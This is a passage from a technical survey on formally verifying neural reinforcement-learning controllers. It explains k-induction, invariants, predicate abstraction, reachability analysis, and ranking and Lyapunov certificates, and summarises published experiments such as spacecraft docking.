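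Encoding mistakes are especially dangerous in proofs because a query with one wrong constraint may be UNSAT for the wrong reason, and an UNSAT answer, unlike a SAT answer, comes with no inputs that a designer can replay. Suppose someone encodes the vehicle's movement as d₁ = u₀ instead of d₁ = d₀ − u₀. The largest possible distances are then 10, 4.5, 1.75 and 0.375. For a goal of 0.5 or less, the k-induction query is UNSAT at k = 4, which seems to prove that the vehicle always comes within 0.5 of the target. In fact, no vehicle that starts above 1 ever does. Reinfier can pass a query to several verifiers, which guards against bugs in any one of them, but they would all return UNSAT for this query. A better safeguard is to check that the encoding accepts a few runs from a simulator. This encoding would have rejected the run 10, 5.5, 3.25, which would have exposed the error.

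### Training a policy so that the proof succeeds

A designer can train the policy with the proof in mind instead of looking for a proof after training. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) did this in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* for a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state is the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions, and the policy chooses the thrust in each direction. The liveness property is that the spacecraft eventually enters a 0.7 by 0.7 metre square around its target.

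The environment suits a verifier well. The standard equations for the relative motion of two nearby spacecraft are linear, so for a fixed time step the next position and velocity are linear functions of the current ones and the thrust. The rest of the benchmark was less convenient, and Mandal and colleagues changed it in several ways:

- They reduced the two hidden layers from 256 neurons each to 20, and replaced the hyperbolic tangent with ReLU.
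- They removed two inputs, the spacecraft's speed and the speed limit at its current distance. They expected that this would make irregular paths less likely and liveness easier to prove.
- They rewarded progress in Manhattan distance, |x| + |y|, instead of straight-line distance.
- They started the spacecraft within 5 metres of the target instead of 150, and trained it to get within 0.25 metres instead of 0.5.

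The two removed inputs were redundant because the position and velocity determine them. They were also nonlinear functions of the other inputs, so a verifier limited to linear constraints cannot represent them exactly. Eliyahu and colleagues had recommended avoiding such inputs after their experience with Pensieve.

Changing the reward to Manhattan distance makes training use the same measure as the induction proof. A move from (5, 0) to (3.5, 3.5) reduces the straight-line distance from 5 to 4.95 metres but increases the Manhattan distance from 5 to 7. A policy trained on straight-line distance could therefore earn a reward for a move that increases the distance used in the proof. The new reward is the sum of two terms that depend on how much closer the spacecraft has come, one on a scale of 5 metres and the other on a scale of 0.5 metres, so that progress still counts near the target.

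Mandal and colleagues report that, with these changes, k-induction could verify liveness. Several methods based on computing reachable states failed on the same benchmark. But the success depends partly on an easier task, since a circle with a radius of 5 metres has only 1/900 of the area of one with a radius of 150 metres. Mandal and colleagues describe larger starting distances as ongoing work.

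Yang and colleagues take a more automatic approach with Reintrainer, a training program that uses Reinfier. It alternates between training and verification. When a policy fails a property, Reintrainer measures how far the policy is from satisfying it and adjusts the rewards accordingly. The final policies satisfied their properties in tests on all six control tasks. Two of the properties were liveness properties, which required the system to reach a target region, but policies from ordinary training satisfied them too. Reintrainer improved the results only for safety properties, on three of the other four tasks. Reinfier also supports reachability analysis, so the approach does not depend on k-induction.

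Few other researchers seem to have taken up k-induction for neural policies. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues has a table of verification methods in which only three entries deal with several steps. These use control-theoretic certificates, runtime monitoring, and temporal logic. But the table is selective, since it also leaves out whiRL.

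## Invariants, abstraction and sets of reachable states

Unrolled queries become slow because each step adds another copy of the policy. Three other techniques rarely need more than one copy at a time: finding an invariant, simplifying the states through abstraction, and computing the reachable states step by step. They are mainly techniques for safety. Abstraction and reachable sets usually allow some runs that the real system does not have, and a single loop among those runs is enough to make a liveness proof fail.

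### Invariants

An invariant is a set of states that contains every initial state and that no transition leaves. Every run stays inside it forever, so if the set contains no bad state, the safety property holds for runs of any length. One query checks that no transition leaves a set R:

∃ x, x′ : x ∈ R ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ x′ ∉ R

Suppose the vehicle starts between 5 and 10, and R contains all distances of 1 or more. The query is then whether some d ≥ 1 gives d − u < 1. The answer is UNSAT, the same result that k-induction used with k = 1. The query needs only one copy of the policy because the next distance depends only on d and u. It would need a second copy only if R also restricted the policy's next output.

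An invariant can also refute a liveness property. Bounded model checking could not determine whether the vehicle eventually comes within 0.5 of its target, but the invariant shows that it never does, because every run stays at 1 or above. A smaller set would be enough to show that at least one run misses the goal. This set must contain an initial state and no good states, and each of its states must have at least one successor in the set.

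An invariant alone is not enough to prove liveness. The condition d ≥ 1 would also hold for a vehicle that stopped permanently at d = 8. An invariant can exclude unreachable states from a k-induction query, but proving progress towards the goal requires a separate argument, such as a ranking function.

Finding a suitable set is the difficult part, and Amir and colleagues point out that it is undecidable in general and very hard in practice. For whiRL 2.0 they designed a semi-automatic search based on a pattern in networked systems, where a query tends to be SAT when the inputs can vary widely and UNSAT when they are tightly restricted. Binary search can then find the point where the result changes.

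Their first search deals with excellent network conditions, in which Aurora should never lower its sending rate but sometimes does. It finds a limit on how negative the output can be:

1. Fix the input ranges that count as excellent conditions.
2. Take two candidate limits, 0 and a very large negative number.
3. Check whether the output can be at or below their midpoint. If the answer is SAT, the midpoint replaces the upper candidate. If it is UNSAT, the midpoint replaces the lower one.
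4. Stop when the candidates are closer together than a chosen precision, and return the lower one.

The network's output always stays above the returned value under these conditions. Each query halves the interval, so twenty queries narrow it by a factor of about a million.

The second search covers heavy losses with low delays. It looks for inputs on which Aurora fails to lower its rate when all sending ratios lie between a lower limit and a user-chosen cap. The search varies the lower limit to find where the result becomes UNSAT, which means that Aurora always lowers its rate if every recent ratio lies between that limit and the cap. Both searches took a few seconds.

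Amir and colleagues ran the second search on several Aurora networks that they had trained on the same data. The networks had earned similar training rewards but failed in different ways. In some, failures depended on how much the losses fluctuated, and the highest sending ratio in every counterexample was at least twice the lowest. In others, failures depended only on the absolute values, and the network behaved correctly for all ratios from 1 up to some value M, but not for a slightly wider range. The threshold of 50.11 that Reinfier later found with a cap of 100 fits the first pattern, since 100 is almost exactly twice 50.11.

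Amir and colleagues call these bounds invariants, but each covers only a single decision. The bound holds whenever the network conditions are in the stated range. It does not show that they will still be in that range after the next step, because the query contains no next state.

Suppose a binary search looks for the smallest L such that the vehicle's speed is at least 1 at every distance from L to 10. The search finds L = 3, but the interval [3, 10] is not an invariant, because a vehicle at 3 moves to 2. A search for an invariant has to include the transition relation and check whether a vehicle at L or above can move below L. This check is SAT for every L above 1 and UNSAT at 1, which gives the invariant [1, 10]. The corresponding search would be pointless for Aurora, because every state is a possible initial state and so the only invariant is the set of all states.

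Binary search is also less dependable when the query includes the transition relation. Narrowing the inputs of a one-step query can only remove violations, so the answer changes at most once. Shrinking a candidate invariant removes starting states, but it also removes states where a transition may end, so it can introduce violations. Suppose a system moves from 2 to 1 and stays still at 1, 3 and 4. No transition leaves {1, 2, 3, 4} or {3, 4}, but one leaves {2, 3, 4}. A search that tested only {2, 3, 4} would wrongly rule out {3, 4}.

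### Dropping inputs

whiRL 2.0 also lets users remove input fields from a query. A removed field may take any value in its range, so one abstract state represents all the real states that agree on the remaining fields. One abstract state can lead to another if at least one real state in the first can lead to a real state in the second. This over-approximates the original system, so an UNSAT answer also holds for that system. If the verifier returns a spurious counterexample, whiRL 2.0 goes back to the original query.

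DeepRM, which assigns a computer cluster's processors and memory to waiting jobs, is the clearest success of this method. The version Amir and colleagues examined has 10 processors, 10 units of memory and a queue of five jobs. The policy has six actions, one to schedule each job and one to wait, and gives each a probability. A small job needs one processor and one unit of memory for one time step, while a large job needs the whole cluster for 20 time steps. Amir and colleagues summarise the earlier results from the first version of whiRL as follows.

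| Free resources | Jobs in the queue | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Small | Waiting never has the highest probability | Holds |
| None | Small | Waiting has the highest probability | Violated |
| None | Large | Waiting has the highest probability | Violated |

They then let all 20 inputs that describe resource use take any value between 0 and 1. Within a few seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that DeepRM always gives a higher probability to scheduling job 2 than to waiting when the five jobs are identical. This holds for small and large jobs, whatever the load on the cluster.

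The proof shows that DeepRM never prefers to wait in either situation, so the two earlier violations are not rare exceptions. The policy would also have favoured job 2 over waiting if the cluster had been full, so the first row is not evidence of good judgement about free resources.

Dropping inputs can also help with liveness. The simplified system still contains every real run, so if a k-induction query on it is UNSAT, the real system also satisfies the liveness property. For DeepRM, the one-step proof instead refutes a liveness property. If the queue stays full of identical jobs, waiting never becomes the preferred action, no matter how long the cluster remains busy.

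### Merging states with predicates

Predicate abstraction takes a list of conditions, called predicates, and merges all states that satisfy the same ones into one abstract state. With the single predicate d ≥ 1, the vehicle has two abstract states, d ≥ 1 and d < 1, and no transition leads from the first to the second. This proves that a vehicle starting between 5 and 10 never comes closer than 1.

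Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, applied the idea to neural policies that choose among a fixed list of actions. Their tool includes only transitions that the policy chooses. To decide whether one abstract state can lead to another, it needs a query with a single copy of the network. There may be many queries, but none contains a chain of decisions.

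In this first version, the user had to supply the predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) names this as the method's most important limitation, along with its need for a formal model of the environment and full access to the network. The choice of predicates strongly affects running time. If there are too few, each abstract state covers a large region and queries about the network take longer to answer, but the number of abstract states grows exponentially as predicates are added.

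Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023), in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, automated the choice with counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which uses each spurious counterexample to improve the abstraction:

1. The tool starts without predicates, so all states form one abstract state.
2. It looks for an abstract path from a start state to an unsafe state. If there is none, the policy is safe.
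3. If it finds a path, it checks whether the environment permits that sequence of actions at all. If not, it adds predicates that track the condition that failed, and returns to step 2.
4. If the environment permits the sequence, the tool runs the policy along one concrete version of the path. If the policy chooses the required action every time, the violation is real.
5. Otherwise there is a state s where the policy chooses a different action. The abstract path exists only because the policy chooses the required action in some other state w, which the abstraction has merged with s. The tool adds predicates that separate s from w, and returns to step 2.

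The kind of false alarm in step 5 comes entirely from the network's decisions, so ordinary programs do not produce it. The tool checks only one concrete version of a path and leaves the rest to later rounds, because checking every version would again require one copy of the network per step. The process still terminates, because the state variables are bounded integers and each round separates at least two states that had been merged.

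The experiments covered 27 policies for three planning problems: stacking blocks, sliding tiles in an 8-puzzle, and driving packages across a bridge with limited capacity. The policies had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 neurons each. The tool had 12 hours per policy.

| Problem | Policies | Proved safe | Violation found | No result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 blocks | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
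| 8 blocks | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 8-puzzle | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Transport | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The fastest proof took 8.6 seconds and the slowest nearly 12 hours. For comparison, the researchers translated the policies into the input language of nuXmv, a general-purpose model checker, and tried six of its methods. None proved any policy safe, although five of the six can do so in principle. Together, the methods found all six violations, and on three policies they were at least ten times as fast as the new tool. All six violations occurred within four steps, and bounded model checking finds such early violations easily.

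This comparison shows that general-purpose tools handle networks poorly, but leaves open how predicate abstraction compares with tools designed for networks, such as whiRL. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann also report a practical limit of about 80 predicates, though two of their proofs used more than 120. Their predicates separate individual states, and describing the boundary between the policy's decisions more precisely remained an open problem. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) addresses how to choose predicates suited to a particular policy.

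### Spurious loops

All of these experiments concern safety, but merging states is much riskier for liveness. Suppose the vehicle's goal is a distance of 2 or less, and an abstraction merges all distances above 2 and up to 4 into one abstract state. A vehicle at 4 moves to 2.5, which is in the same abstract state, so the abstraction has a transition from this state to itself. A model checker can follow that transition forever and report that the vehicle never arrives. In reality, every vehicle in this range reaches the goal within two steps.

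The loop does not invalidate a safety proof, because an abstract run that stays at distances from 2 to 4 never reaches a distance below 1, however often it repeats. But any loop outside the goal is a counterexample to liveness.

Splitting the merged state at 3 removes the loop. Distances above 3 and up to 4 lead to distances between 2 and 2.5, and distances above 2 and up to 3 lead to the goal. With further cuts at 5 and 9, the abstraction covers all distances up to 10 and has no loop outside the goal, which proves liveness.

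The number of pieces depends on where the cuts are. For a goal of 1.001 or less, pieces of equal width can be at most 0.001 wide because the vehicle moves so slowly near the goal, so about 9,000 are needed. If each piece is twice as wide as the one before, 14 are enough, but choosing these widths requires knowing that this vehicle halves its remaining distance.

Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, avoid part of the problem by training the policy on merged states from the start. Their tool divides the state space into boxes and gives the network the limits of a box instead of the exact state, so the policy chooses the same action everywhere in the box. For each box, the tool evaluates the network once, computes bounds on the states that can follow that action, and adds a transition to every box that overlaps those bounds. An ordinary model checker can then test the resulting finite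 graph for safety and liveness.

If a property fails, Trainify splits the boxes where it fails and continues training on the finer division. Jin and colleagues do not check whether a counterexample is real, because they cannot tell which initial state within a box would lead to it. A false alarm therefore causes extra rounds of splitting and training. To limit the number of boxes, the tool splits only along variables that appear in the property.

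Trainify verified all 16 combinations of network and property in its evaluation on six control tasks. Six of these concerned liveness. The table compares them with conventionally trained policies, which the researchers checked with Verisig 2.0, a tool that computes reachable sets. B1 and B2 are standard nonlinear systems that must reach a target region. Trainify's times are averages per round of verification.

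| Liveness property | Hidden layers | Trainify | Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 16 | 26.8 s | 45.5 s |
| Mountain car reaches the hilltop | 2 × 200 | 29.1 s | 3,709 s |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 89.0 s | 4.6 s |
| B1 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 66 s | 28.2 s |
| B2 reaches its target | 2 × 20 | 1.2 s | Unknown after 4.8 s |
| B2 reaches its target | 2 × 100 | 1.3 s | Unknown after 55.3 s |

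The size of the network hardly affects Trainify's verification times, because verification treats the network as a black box. In simulation, both conventional policies for B2 sometimes missed the target, so the property was false for them and no verifier could have proved it. Verisig verified eight of the 16 combinations, but six of the other eight involved properties that it does not support. The comparison therefore reflects the range of properties Verisig supports more than its accuracy.

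However, Trainify can verify only policies trained in this way, so it cannot check an existing policy that takes exact states as input. The number of boxes can also grow rapidly with the number of variables. With ten intervals per variable, four variables give 10,000 boxes.

### Sets of reachable states

Reachability analysis starts with the set of initial states and computes the set of possible states after one step, then after two, and so on. Each set contains the states of all runs at that step, so the analysis needs one pass through the policy and the environment per step. The table below gives the exact sets for the vehicle starting between 5 and 10. The right-hand column gives the sets that result from treating distance and speed as independent.

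| Step | Exact set | Distance and speed independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [5, 10] | [5, 10] |
| 1 | [3, 5.5] | [0.5, 8] |
| 2 | [2, 3.25] | [−3, 8] |
| 3 | [1.5, 2.125] | [−6.5, 8] |
| 4 | [1.25, 1.5625] | [−10, 8] |

The exact set at step 4 lies entirely below 2, which proves that every vehicle comes within 2 of its target in at most four steps. The other calculation never proves this, because from step 2 onwards its lower bound on speed is 0 and its upper bound on distance therefore stays at 8. It also cannot prove that the distance stays at 1 or above. The bounds that modern verifiers use express speed as a function of distance, and in this example they give the exact sets.

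A liveness proof must show that every run reaches the goal, but different runs can reach it at different steps. Suppose the goal is a distance between 3 and 5. None of the exact sets lies entirely in that range, because some vehicles pass through it before others arrive. We can therefore remove the states that have met the goal before computing each next step. At the start, this leaves only distances above 5. After one step, the remaining distances are above 5 and at most 5.5, and the next step brings all of them into the range.

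To verify safety, the analysis checks whether any set of reachable states contains a bad state, but this covers only the steps computed. To cover infinite runs, it must reach a step whose set adds no new states. The union of the sets so far is then an invariant.

Exact sets may never reach that point. The vehicle's lower limits are 5, 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on. They keep falling towards 1, so every set contains distances that no earlier set did. Rounding the limits outwards to whole numbers solves the problem. The sets become [5, 10], [3, 6], [2, 4] and [1, 3], and the next one, [1, 2], adds no new distances. Their union, [1, 10], is an invariant and proves that the vehicle never comes closer than 1.

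*Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity* (Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker, 2021) presents a method that lets the user control this trade-off. It encloses each set of reachable states in a shape whose sides face in directions the user chooses. A rectangle bounds only the individual variables, while an octagon also bounds the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For each direction, a mixed-integer program computes how far the next set can extend.

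In one test problem from Bacci and colleagues, a policy accelerates or brakes a car that follows another driving at a constant 28 metres per second, and the cars must never touch. Rectangles are too coarse because they store the two positions separately, so they can combine the rearmost position of the front car with the foremost position of the rear car, which looks like a crash. Octagons track the gap, but they also track how far the cars have driven. This distance grows forever, so every new set differs from the earlier ones. Bacci and colleagues therefore chose a shape that limits the gap and the difference in speed but leaves out the absolute positions, and this produced a safe invariant.

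The table shows how many policies the method proved safe for unlimited time, with a limit of 300 seconds per policy. The "step" column gives the average step at which the sets stopped growing in the successful cases.

| Task | Shape | Proved safe | Step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | Rectangle | 11 of 11 | 237 | 40 s |
| Bouncing ball | Octagon | 11 of 11 | 203 | 47 s |
| Following a car, exact sensors | Custom | 20 of 22 | 467 | 171 s |
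| Following a car, sensor error up to 0.05 | Custom | 5 of 22 | 226 | 124 s |
| Cart-pole, step of 0.001 s | Custom | 4 of 6 | 27 | 67 s |
| Cart-pole, step of 0.02 s | Custom | 3 of 6 | 100 | 174 s |

The networks had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, or 32 for the ball. An unrolled query with 467 copies of such a network would be impractical to solve, so this is a substantial advance over bounded model checking. But someone had to design a suitable shape for each harder task. Bacci and colleagues conclude from the fourth row that few policies remain safe when the sensors are slightly wrong. The figures do not establish this, because a method that over-approximates can fail to prove that a safe policy is safe.

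Their method does not address liveness. A car that always brakes would pass the safety check, as they acknowledge, although it would fall ever further behind.

### How far the analysis reaches

Errors in the computed sets accumulate from step to step, as they do in unrolled queries. In 2021, Everett and colleagues published a method for neural feedback loops, their term for a policy and its environment in a closed loop. The method propagates sets through linear approximations of the system, and Marzari and colleagues describe the accumulation of errors as its main weakness. The usual remedy is to split the initial set into smaller pieces.

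The vehicle example shows how much computation splitting can require. If the calculation treats distance and speed as independent, the computed interval becomes 1.5 times as wide at each step, while the true set becomes half as wide. After four steps, the computed interval is 81 times as wide as the true set. Proving the four-step bound from [5, 10] then takes 29 equal pieces. A system with six variables that each needed as many pieces would have about 595 million combinations. Better bounds, such as CLIPPER's, reduce the need for splitting, but the quadrotor and docking tasks were still too hard for that tool.

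Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, argue that such approximations can make it impossible to certify a safe system. Their alternative works backwards from the end of a fixed period to give each state a value, which is the smallest distance from danger that any combination of disturbances and sensor errors could cause before the period ends. A positive value means that the system stays safe if it starts in that state.

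If the policy is a neural network, a verifier first bounds the actions the policy might choose at each state when the sensors are wrong. The backward calculation then assumes the worst action within those bounds. The proof is still valid, but the bounds bring back some of the conservatism that Lin and colleagues set out to avoid. They applied the method to aircraft taxiing and to a rover with a neural controller.

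Working backwards is also a natural way to prove liveness. For the vehicle's goal of 2 or less, it gives the same limits on the starting distance as k-induction: 3, 5, 9 and 17 for one to four steps. Like k-induction, it works only if some fixed number of steps is enough for every initial state.

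## Ranking and Lyapunov certificates for liveness

k-induction and backward reachability both need one number of steps that is enough for every start, so they cannot prove that a vehicle starting at any distance comes within 2 of its target. A ranking function can. It assigns a number V(x) to every state x and meets two conditions:

- V has a lower bound m, so V(x) ≥ m for every state.
- For some fixed ε > 0, V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every transition from a state x outside the goal to a state x′.

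Every run then reaches the goal. If the first n states of a run from x₀ lie outside the goal, then V(xₙ) ≤ V(x₀) − nε. But V(xₙ) ≥ m, so n is at most (V(x₀) − m)/ε, and the run reaches the goal within that many steps.

A ranking function is an example of a certificate, a function on states that proves something about whole runs even though each check covers only one step. The check is the query

∃ x, x′ : ¬G(x) ∧ T(x, x′) ∧ V(x) − V(x′) < ε,

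where G(x) again means "x is a good state". It contains one copy of the policy, however long the runs are. UNSAT proves the liveness property. Related certificates exist for random environments and for goals that must recur.

For the vehicle with a goal of d ≤ 2, V = d and ε = 0.5 are enough. V falls by the speed u at each step, so the query is whether u can be below 0.5 when d is above 2. The speed there is always more than 0.5 · (2 − 1) = 0.5, so the answer is UNSAT. A vehicle starting at 10 therefore reaches the goal within 16 steps, because each step outside the goal reduces d by at least 0.5 and 10 − 16 · 0.5 = 2. The vehicle actually needs only four steps. The bound is loose because ε has to hold for the slowest step, just outside the goal, while the first step from 10 covers 4.5.

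Setting V = log₂(d − 1) gives a better bound. This function falls by exactly 1 at each step, because d − 1 halves. It starts at about 3.17 for d = 10 and is positive only outside the goal, so it proves that the vehicle arrives within four steps. But it is not piecewise linear, so many verifiers cannot handle it, and choosing it requires knowing how the vehicle slows down.

The argument for V = d still holds without an upper limit on distance. The vehicle moves by more than 0.5 per step at every distance above 2, so from a distance d₀ it arrives within 2(d₀ − 2) steps. However, a tool that computes bounds over a box of inputs, such as α,β-CROWN, still needs some limit on the distance.

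If the environment allows several successors, V must decrease for all of them. With a current of up to 0.25, the vehicle gets closer by more than 0.25 at every distance above 2, so ε = 0.25 works and the bound from a distance of 10 is 32 steps. With a current of up to 1, no ranking function exists, because the vehicle can stay at a distance of 3 and V(3) − V(3) is zero for any V. Any loop outside the goal also rules out a ranking function, even if the loop is spurious, as with k-induction.

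### Convergence without arrival

Suppose the vehicle starts between 5 and 10 and its goal is a distance of 0.5 or less. V = d is never negative and falls at every step, but the vehicle never gets past 1 because the decreases shrink towards zero. If the definition only required V to fall by any amount at each step, it would prove a false property. Requiring a fixed minimum decrease ε prevents this. For any ε the designer chooses, the vehicle at distance 1 + ε moves by only ε/2, so the query is SAT.

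Control theory uses a similar certificate, the Lyapunov function, to prove asymptotic stability. This means that runs starting close to an equilibrium stay close and converge to it, though they may never reach it. A Lyapunov function resembles a measure of energy. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and decreases along every run. For distances d ≥ 1, V = d − 1 is a Lyapunov function for the vehicle. It proves that the distance converges to 1, although a vehicle that starts farther away never reaches 1.

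The two ideas meet when the goal is a region around the equilibrium. In the form that Li and colleagues use for systems with discrete steps, the decrease condition is

V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), for some κ > 0.

At states where V(x) is above a level c, each step then lowers V by more than κc. So V is also a ranking function for the goal V ≤ c, with ε = κc, and every run reaches that goal in finitely many steps. For the vehicle, κ is 0.5. With c = 1, the goal is d − 1 ≤ 1, which means a distance of 2 or less, and ε is 0.5 as before.

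A ranking function does not prove stability, because it places no condition on what happens after a run reaches the goal. For example, a robot that reaches its charging station and then drives away has still met the liveness requirement.

The Lyapunov condition also bounds the effect of a disturbance. If the disturbance can add up to v to V at each step, V is only guaranteed to fall towards v/κ instead of zero. For the vehicle with a current of up to 1, v/κ is 2, which corresponds to a distance of 3. The strongest current holds the vehicle at this distance, so the bound is exact in this case. Li and colleagues prove that runs of a system with disturbances remain in a region V ≤ ρ if v/κ is at most ρ.

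### Reaching a goal while avoiding danger

Control theorists use barrier functions to prove safety. A barrier function is high at unsafe states and low at initial ones, and no run can climb from the low level to the high one. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, combine this with a ranking function in a reach-while-avoid certificate. It uses two levels, β and α, with β < α:

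- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- V(x) − V(x′) ≥ ε for every transition from a state x outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.

V also needs a lower bound. V starts at or below β and falls until the run reaches the goal, so it cannot rise to α on the way. For example, with V = d, β = 10, α = 11 and ε = 0.5, a vehicle that starts at a distance between 5 and 10 reaches a distance of 2 without the distance ever rising to 11.

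The decrease condition applies only where V is at most β, so a certificate can exclude states that no run reaches. Suppose the vehicle's distance d starts between 5 and 10, and the goal is to bring it between 1 and 2. For k-induction, the unreachable state d = 0.8 was an obstacle, and the designer had to prove separately that no run gets below 1. Here the designer only needs to set V = d for d ≥ 1 and V = 11 for d < 1, with β = 10. V is then above β at d = 0.8, so the decrease condition does not apply there.

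The conditions guarantee safety only until the run reaches the goal, but Mandal and colleagues formally define the task to require that a run avoid unsafe states at all times. The certificate proves this only if the run ends at the goal, which is a reasonable assumption for docking but not for a vehicle that has to keep driving.

### Learning the certificate

The vehicle's certificate was easy to guess. For more complicated systems, engineers used to design certificates by hand or search for them among polynomials, which restricts the systems they can handle. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) instead made V a second neural network and trained it together with the controller, calling a solver to find states that violate the conditions. This train-and-verify loop has the formal name counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS):

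1. Sample states and compute the successor of each.
2. Train V until it meets the conditions at all the samples.
3. Ask a verifier whether any state violates a condition.
4. If the answer is SAT, add the returned state to the samples and go back to step 2. If every answer is UNSAT, stop.

Training minimises a penalty such as ReLU(δ + ε + V(x′) − V(x)), which is zero when V falls by at least ε + δ. The margin δ makes it more likely that V also falls by at least ε at states between the samples. The proof depends only on the final check, so a badly designed training procedure can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

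That final check is a query about one composed network. The network takes a state, computes the action with the policy, computes the next state with a model of the environment, and compares V at the two states. It contains the policy once and V twice. In the docking study below, the policy has 40 hidden neurons and V has 60, so the query has 160. Unrolling the same policy over 50 steps would require 2,000 hidden neurons.

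The loop may train V alone or change the policy as well. Changing both is easier, because a policy that makes slow or roundabout progress can be adjusted to fit the certificate. But the result then applies to the new policy, not the one that reinforcement learning produced.

If the loop finds no certificate, that proves nothing about the policy. With V = d and ε = 1, the query for the goal of 2 or less is SAT, because a vehicle at 2.5 moves by only 0.75. The vehicle still always reaches its goal, so the counterexample refutes only this choice of V and ε. A lasso would refute the property itself.

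If every run of a deterministic closed loop reaches the goal, the number of steps left is a ranking function with ε = 1. For the vehicle, this number is 0 at distances up to 2, then 1 up to 3, 2 up to 5 and 3 up to 9. A ReLU network cannot represent this function exactly, because the network is continuous and the function jumps. A continuous ranking function, such as the logarithm, may exist, but the chosen network may be too small to represent it, training may fail to find it, or the verifier may run out of time. No algorithm can always determine whether a ranking function exists, because such an algorithm would also decide whether the goal is reachable, which is undecidable even in piecewise-linear environments.

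Marzari and colleagues write that methods of this kind "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden". This is fair, since the verifier still has to cover the whole relevant state space, although it no longer has to follow the system over time.

### Docking a spacecraft

Mandal and colleagues tested reach-while-avoid certificates on the docking task that the same group had used for k-induction, now with a safety requirement as well. The spacecraft has a mass of 12 kilograms and a thrust of up to 1 newton in each direction. Its speed limit depends on its distance from the target:

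speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance,

in metres and seconds. This allows about 0.22 metres per second at 10 metres. The goal is again the 0.7-metre square around the target, which just fits inside the benchmark's circular docking region with a diameter of 1 metre.

The team first trained policies of several sizes with the PPO algorithm and simulated each on 4,000 random runs of up to 2,000 steps.

| Neurons per hidden layer | Runs within the speed limit | Runs that docked | Average steps to dock |
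|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 100% | 10% | 1,821 |
| 8, 8 | 11% | 100% | 389 |
| 16, 16 | 30% | 100% | 50 |
| 32, 32 | 5% | 100% | 59 |
| 64, 64 | 100% | 100% | 55 |
| 64, 64, 64, 64 | 100% | 99% | 58 |
| 200, 200 | 92% | 100% | 51 |

The smallest policy never broke the speed limit but rarely docked. The next three always docked but usually broke the limit. Size alone did not ensure safety, since the policy with 200 neurons per layer still broke the limit in 8% of runs.

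Unrolling was not realistic because docking took at least 50 steps on average. The team also tried two other methods. For k-induction, they looked for properties that imply docking, such as a distance that shrinks over a few steps. They kept finding counterexamples where the spacecraft was already close to the target along one axis, because it manoeuvres in complicated ways there. By contrast, the group's other 2024 paper, *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, reports that k-induction could verify liveness. Dividing the state space into a grid failed because the abstraction contained loops even with very small cells. The loops came mainly from states with velocities close to zero, especially near the docking region.

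The speed limit could not be encoded exactly, because speed and distance are square roots of sums of squares and Marabou, the verifier in this study, accepts only piecewise-linear conditions. The team instead used upper and lower bounds on each. For a vector (a, b), the simplest lower bound on its length is the larger of |a| and |b|, and the simplest upper bound is √2 times that number. Measuring along more directions gives tighter bounds. The encoding treats a state as unsafe if the upper bound on its speed reaches the limit calculated from the lower bound on its distance. This over-approximates the set of unsafe states, so an UNSAT answer remains valid.

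### Filtering and composition

Certificates in the standard form were very hard to train. The study's first improvement, filtering, fixes V by hand at the goal and at unsafe states, and uses the network only for the other states. For example, the vehicle starts between 5.5 and 6.5 and must not end a step between 4 and 5, where its sensor fails. V = d is not a valid certificate because unsafe states have lower values than initial ones. Setting V = 20 from 4 to 5 and leaving V = d elsewhere fixes this, with β = 6.5, α = 20 and ε = 0.5 for a goal of 2 or less. Without filtering, a network would have to learn this steep bump in V from samples.

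The condition on unsafe states now holds by construction, so it needs no query. Giving the goal a low value also helps training, because an untrained network may otherwise assign high values to some goal states, and a step into the goal can then increase V. The remaining query checks whether any safe state outside the goal with V ≤ β can lead to an unsafe state, or to a state outside the goal where V has not fallen by ε.

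The team fixed V at −10 in the goal and 1.2 at unsafe states, with β = 1, α = 1.00001 and ε = 0.0000001. With these values, the certificate proves that the spacecraft docks but gives no useful bound on the number of steps. If V is never below −10, the bound is 11/0.0000001, or 110 million steps, for a manoeuvre that took about 50 in simulation. Training aimed for V to fall by 0.0001 at every sample, a thousand times the decrease that the verifier then checked.

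In each experiment, the spacecraft starts at rest in a square around the target, and it counts as unsafe if it leaves a larger square that extends 1 metre further on every side. Each setting had five attempts of up to 12 hours each.

| Starting positions | Successes without filtering | Successes with filtering | Average time with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within ±1 m | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.4 hours |
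| Within ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.9 hours |
| Within ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1.8 hours |
| Within ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Within ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | – |

The averages cover successful attempts only. The one success without filtering took three hours.

The second improvement, composition, covers larger starting areas with a series of policies, each with its own certificate. The first policy docks the spacecraft from a small square. The second starts from a larger square and only has to bring the spacecraft to a state that the first certificate covers, meaning a position and velocity with V ≤ β that is safe for the first policy. A simple rule switches between policies, and the whole manoeuvre ends after finitely many steps because each stage does.

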